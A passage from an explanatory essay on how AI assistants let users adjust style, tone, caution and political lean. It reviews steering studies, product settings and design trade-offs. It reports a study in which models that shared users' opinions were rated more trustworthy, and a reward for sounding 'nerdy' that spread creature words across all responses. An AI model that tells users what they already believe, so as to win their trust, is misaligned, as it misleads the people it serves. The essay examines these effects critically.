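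Suppose a text scores 0.4 on both difficulty and formality, and a user wants to raise difficulty to 0.7 without changing formality. The model's rewrite scores 0.6 on both. The steering error is the rewrite's distance from the target, √(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.22. The model raised difficulty by 0.2 instead of the requested 0.3, so its miscalibration is 0.1/0.3 = 0.33. It also raised formality by 0.2, and the text moved √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28 in total, so the score for side effects is 0.2/0.28 = 0.71, where 0 means no side effects and 1 means that all the movement was unwanted.

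The models' rewrites typically had large side effects. Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest of the models tested, with a median of 0.718. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change than smaller ones, but their side effects were nearly as large. When Llama 3.3 was asked for harder text, with no mention of formality, it tended to make the text more formal too. Its median steering error was 0.404 when a request moved difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when it moved them in opposite directions.

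More detailed instructions reduced miscalibration, but side effects remained severe. Picking the best of four attempts gave the small Llama 3.1 8B a lower median error (0.404) than GPT-4.1 had with one attempt (0.429). Each further doubling of the number of attempts lowered the error by at most 0.031.

Chang and colleagues then trained the small model with reinforcement learning, penalising steering error on difficulty and formality only. The average error fell from 0.300 to 0.119. Without this training, the best of 128 attempts had an average error of 0.210. Side effects rose from 0.147 to 0.160, but before training the model had copied the text in 13% of cases, which avoids side effects without doing what the user asked.

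Newer models may well do better, and some of these side effects may not bother anyone. For example, a reader who asks for a harder text might expect it to sound more formal. But separate sliders for two attributes imply that users can change one without changing the other, and this evidence suggests that they often can't.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 steering methods, including several that change activations, on two small Gemma models in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*. For each of 500 concepts, they generated 72 pairs of responses, with one response in each pair expressing the concept and the other not. GPT-4o-mini then scored the steered models' responses from 0 to 2 for how clearly they expressed the concept, how relevant they were to the request and how fluent they were. The table shows changes from the unmodified 2-billion-parameter model for 50 of the concepts.

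| Method | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction written for the concept by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Same fixed instruction for every concept | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added parameters | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Learned direction, with strength adjusted for each token | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

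The simple method for finding a direction, in the last row, did worst. More elaborate methods expressed the concept more strongly than a tailored instruction did, but had larger side effects. The same held when Yang and colleagues averaged eleven side effects, including losses in mathematics, knowledge and safety. On either model, no method that changed activations expressed the concept more strongly than the tailored instruction without larger side effects. Stronger interventions generally did more damage, and most methods reduced relevance and fluency more in other languages than in English.

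The concepts came from a list of sparse autoencoder features, which also includes concepts about code and mathematics. Forcing an unrelated concept into an answer is bound to make it less relevant, so a control for warmth or length might do less harm. With activation methods, a designer can also vary the strength continuously, which is hard to do with words such as "slightly" and "much".

Some side effects of a control appear only in abilities that seem unrelated to it. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, trained a small network to adjust many sparse autoencoder features at once so that a model would fit a preference dataset. In the 9-billion-parameter model, style and formatting features rose from 12% of the active features to about 42%, while features related to concepts such as honesty and safety fell from 19% to about 9%. The model fitted the preferences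 better than a fully fine-tuned version did, but its score on a mathematics test fell from 76% to 0%. A single slider would change the model much less, but its developers should still test mathematics as well as tone.

### What current assistants offer

ChatGPT users can keep the default style or choose Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient or Cynical. They can also adjust four settings (warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji) to More, Default or Less, according to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reports that these settings arrived in December 2025. Together, the seven styles and four settings allow 567 combinations.

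Emoji and formatting are sensible choices, because they were among the features that divided people most in the studies by Fradkin and Movva and their colleagues. Length is not one of the four, although the Efficient style gives shorter answers and OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) announced a trial of a conciseness setting. ChatGPT can also offer to update users' settings when they ask for a certain tone. The chosen style may not apply to requests for code or an email draft, which follow the instructions and context instead. Saved memories can also override it.

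Other companies rely more on written instructions. Claude once had presets such as Formal and Concise, and Anthropic's *Tailor Claude’s responses to your personal style* introduced custom styles based on a user's writing samples. *Styles are moving to skills* announces that Anthropic is removing most presets and turning custom styles into skills, saved instructions that users can switch on. Google (2026) lets people save rules for its Gemini assistant in Google Docs, such as "Always respond in bullet points". Google's *Custom instructions for Gemini in Workspace now available in more apps* (2026) extends this to Gmail, Drive and other products. Each account can have up to 1,000 active rules, according to Android Authority's *You can now stop repeating yourself to Gemini in Google Docs* (2026).

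The companies have published little about how people use these settings. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which explains why ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins so often, reports that a former preset called Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in ChatGPT's other responses. A 2.5% share is small but could still mean a great many people, and it doesn't measure how satisfied they were.

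The goblin side effect also reached people who had never used the control. OpenAI had trained the model with a reward for sounding nerdy, and that reward tended to favour responses with creature words. The use of these words then grew by nearly the same proportion in responses without the preset as in responses with it. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it also mentioned goblins often.

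In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, OpenAI executive Simo reports from the company's user research that many people prefer simple, guided choices, while power users want much finer control. Simo also says that most people want a single assistant that adapts to the conversation, direct at some times and empathetic at others. Simo gives no numbers, so the size of these groups is unclear.

Jayasiriwardene and colleagues likewise found that people set the sliders differently depending on whether they wanted information, emotional support or feedback on their leadership. Across all three, they shared baseline preferences for Decency, Engagement and Serviceability. If nearly everyone wants a decent and helpful assistant, those qualities belong in the default and don't need a slider. Participants were given sliders and a task that encouraged them to experiment, so the study can't show how often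 people would adjust a chatbot at home.

### Which design suits which kind of difference?

If people differ along a few axes, a few sliders would serve them well, and a short questionnaire could set the starting positions. A company would probably learn more by asking users directly whether they want shorter answers than by inferring it from a handful of their choices. If people have many separate tastes, the sliders will miss most of what they want. If their tastes are mostly unstable, positions inferred from their choices will mostly reflect chance.

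Presets suit a population that falls into a few types, because one click sets many features at once, but they are a poor choice if tastes are independent. Suppose users are evenly and independently split on length, warmth and emoji, and a company offers two presets, one for long, warm responses full of emoji and one for short, cool responses without emoji. Only a quarter of users would get all three features the way they like them, and the rest would have to accept one they dislike. Three separate switches would suit everybody. Since there is no convincing evidence of distinct types, separate switches are the safer choice for features that a company can control separately.

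Free-text instructions and memory can accommodate tastes that no designer thought of, including those that apply only to certain requests. They are the best option if people have many separate tastes. If people differ on only a few things, writing rules is needless work, and many users will never do it. The rules in a long list can also contradict each other, since a thousand rules contain almost 500,000 pairs. A model may apply a rule in the wrong context, such as using a rule for work emails in a message to a friend. *CUPID* and MemPABench found that current models often make this sort of mistake.

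If few of people's tastes are stable, a company should work on a better default and on following requests made in the conversation. If tastes are in fact stable, someone who always wants short answers may have to ask for them every day, and someone who doesn't know they can ask will get worse answers. But a user can easily correct a request in the next message, whereas a mistaken profile can affect months of conversations without the user knowing why. When the evidence is unclear, it therefore seems sensible to start with a good default and add controls for features on which many people are known to differ.

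### Should a control name a feature or a quality?

Concrete features such as length, emoji and headings are easier to adjust reliably. Users can see whether a setting worked, and developers can test it by counting words or emoji. People's requests for shorter or longer answers also predicted their choices in PRISM better than their general priorities did.

Controls for abstract qualities such as warmth could be useful because people may care about warmth without knowing which words produce it. Someone who wants a kinder assistant could choose fewer lists and more emoji and still get a cold answer about a bereavement. A single warmth setting, unlike a fixed number of emoji, can change different things in different conversations.

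Two people may mean different things by "warm", and Eldagla and colleagues found that two models can also interpret the same concept differently. Designers can reduce the confusion by describing the behaviour behind each label. For example, OpenAI describes its lower warmth setting as a more neutral tone with "the same response length and completeness".

OpenAI's own examples show how hard it is to change only the tone of a response. OpenAI illustrates the settings with advice on preparing for a job interview. The less warm answer recommends researching the company and checking the logistics, while the warmer one mentions neither. These are short illustrations, not a test, but a user comparing them would be choosing between different advice as well as different tones.

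### Should users control caution and political lean?

If a user chooses very short answers and they turn out to be too short, that user suffers nearly all of the harm. Choosing a less cautious model can also affect other people. Someone who wants fewer refusals might be a nurse asking about overdoses or a person planning to poison somebody, and both would choose the same slider setting. This is a strong reason to keep limits on dangerous help outside users' control, and OpenAI states that its styles do not change the safety rules.

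But caution also includes warnings and suggestions to see a professional, which mostly affect the user. An experienced nurse may reasonably want to turn these off. The main objection is that people don't always know when they need a warning, so a setting chosen for convenience could hide an important one. A company could let users reduce routine warnings while keeping those about immediate danger.

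Supporters of letting users adjust a model's political lean can point out that no default seems neutral to everybody. If a company picks one answer for hundreds of millions of people, it imposes its own idea of balance, whereas a visible setting at least lets users choose. OpenAI's *The power of personalized AI* (2025) describes large differences between users' versions of ChatGPT as intentional, while instructing the model to take an objective point of view by default. Users who can write their own instructions can already ask for a conservative or liberal perspective, so leaving out a slider only makes getting one less convenient.

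The main argument against such a setting is that people may trust a model more because it agrees with them. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people each discuss a controversial topic with a version of GPT-5 for three to five minutes. The researchers randomly assigned the model a position for or against, and an extroverted or introverted personality. Participants rated models that shared their opinion as more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. Matching their personality had little or no benefit, and introverts found the introverted model less trustworthy and competent.

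A political slider would therefore probably be popular, and a company that judged it by user satisfaction would call it a success. But the researchers had assigned the positions at random, so agreement caused the higher ratings for competence. If agreement makes people more confident in one-sided answers, they may find it harder to notice when those answers are wrong. Simo also warns against personalisation that "only reinforces your worldview". The experiment measured reactions to a single short conversation, so it can't show whether months with an agreeable model would make people's opinions more extreme.

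The possible gain in approval over balanced answers is also fairly small. Someone preparing for a debate can ask for one side's best arguments without making every later answer lean the same way. If a company offers a lasting political setting, users should have to choose it themselves and be able to see that it is on. If the company instead inferred their politics from past conversations, it could slant their answers without their asking.
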